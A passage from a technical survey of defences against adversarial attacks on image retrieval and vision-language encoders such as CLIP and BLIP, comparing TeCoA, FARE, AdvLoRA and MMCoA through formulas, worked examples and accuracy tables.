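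A high robustness score can also hide a successful attack. An attack that lowers a product ranked near the top moves it 10.5% of the way down the list when the model is trained with ACT, 4.2% with hardness manipulation and 3.7% with CA-TRIDE. The last result scores 96 out of 100 for robustness, but in a gallery of 60,000 pictures, 3.7% is about place 2,200, far too low for a shopper to see. With a budget of 2, ACT kept products at 1.7%, or about place 1,000.

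Re-ID faces the same difficulty, since a person escapes by dropping below the results an operator reads. Two groups that attacked re-ID models also proposed defences. Bai and colleagues train what they call a metric-preserving network, and Bouniot and colleagues adapt adversarial training to distances between embeddings. The bird and car tests resemble re-ID in that their test classes don't occur in training. ACT's large loss of clean accuracy on those tests suggests that making re-ID robust for unfamiliar people could also greatly reduce clean accuracy, although the later methods show that the loss on cars can be small.

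### One robust encoder for several tasks

Many vision-language systems share an image encoder such as CLIP's. A developer can make this encoder robust once and reuse it for search, captioning and question answering, instead of training each system against attacks separately.

TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder with text labels. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, use it as their main baseline. It turns each class name into a sentence, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and uses the similarities between the image and these sentences as class scores. With $f_\theta$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder, $t_y$ for the correct sentence and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the scores differ, it solves

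$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\; -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The text encoder stays fixed. This makes it possible to train with a label loss again, but the image encoder only has to preserve the differences that the labels capture. A sleeping dog and a running dog are paired with the same sentence, so training may discard the difference between them, which a captioner needs.

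FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new one to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\; \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Suppose the original encoder gives a photograph of a dog the embedding (1.0, 0.2), and a perturbation moves the embedding to (0.1, 0.9). The loss is 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30. If the new encoder gives the perturbed photograph (0.9, 0.3), the loss is 0.02.

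FARE's inner attack is much like EST's, since both push an embedding away from its clean position. But FARE measures the shift from a fixed point, so the model can't reduce its loss by shrinking the embedding space. For example, if the embedding of a cat should be (0.2, 1.0), an encoder that places both the cat and another animal at (0.6, 0.6) has a loss of 0.32 for each.

The encoder also suits several tasks because its target is fixed. A decoder trained on the original embeddings receives nearly the same input as before, so the developer can replace the encoder without retraining the rest. The new encoder should therefore weaken the embedding attacks on both captioners and image search. The protection is partial, because a decoder can still turn a small remaining shift in the embedding into a different word. It also covers only the pixels, so an attacker can still change the text.

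### Training fewer weights

Adversarial training of a large model needs a lot of memory if it updates every weight. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. For a 768 by 768 matrix, thin matrices of rank 10 reduce the number of trained weights from 589,824 to 15,360.

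Ordinary LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. The new method, AdvLoRA, instead groups the columns of $W_0$ into clusters and uses the cluster centres and the distances to them as starting values. It then adjusts $A$ and $B$ so that their product is close to $W_0$, and learns a factor $\alpha$ that controls how much they contribute:

$$Y = XW_0 + \alpha\, XAB$$

Ji and colleagues applied this to BLIP for text-image and text-video retrieval. They perturbed only the pixels, and only 20% of the frames in videos. The performance of models adapted with ordinary methods fell by about 31% on average under attack. They report that plain LoRA remained vulnerable even with adversarial training, while AdvLoRA improved robustness with few trainable weights. The method saves memory and storage, but training still runs PGD on every batch.

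### Defending against changed words

An encoder trained only on perturbed images has no protection against a changed caption. This may be why the set-level guidance attack succeeded more often on robust versions of CLIP than on ordinary CLIP.

Zhou, Bai and colleagues therefore train both encoders with a method called MMCoA, which adds two losses. One matches perturbed images with clean texts, as TeCoA does, and the other matches clean images with altered texts. The table shows classification accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning on the same dataset. The attacks are 100-step PGD for images and BERT-Attack for the class sentences.

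| Model | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

TeCoA barely helps against changed words, which also limits its accuracy when the attacker changes both inputs. MMCoA improves every column here, including clean accuracy, but on Tiny ImageNet its clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning (76.1% compared with 79.0%).

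The joint attack isn't the strongest possible test, because it computes the changes to the image and the text separately, so they can partly cancel. CLIP without fine-tuning was right slightly more often when both inputs were attacked than when only the image was. MMCoA also trains on the same kinds of attack that the test uses. An attack that coordinates the two changes, such as Co-Attack, is harder to defend against, and the researchers include it in a broader evaluation on retrieval.

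Robustness also has to carry over to new data. When trained on one image per ImageNet class, MMCoA averaged 4.9% accuracy under the joint attack across 15 datasets, about the same as CLIP's 4.6%. With five images per class, it reached 48.2% on STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals, compared with 38.4% for TeCoA and 24.1% for CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet itself was still only 4.5%.

Classification uses one sentence per class, but in retrieval a photograph can have several captions. The set-level guidance attack moves the photograph away from all of them, so a defence for retrieval should probably train on all of them too.

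Altered texts also carry a risk that perturbed images don't, because BERT-Attack often changes what a caption means, as when a pink dress becomes turquoise. A model trained to match the photograph with the altered caption may come to treat the two colours as interchangeable. It would then resist the attack in the standard test but be worse at finding a turquoise dress. Classification accuracy can't show this, because the class sentences contain no such details. A better test would give the model true and false captions that differ by one word and check whether it still scores the true one higher.
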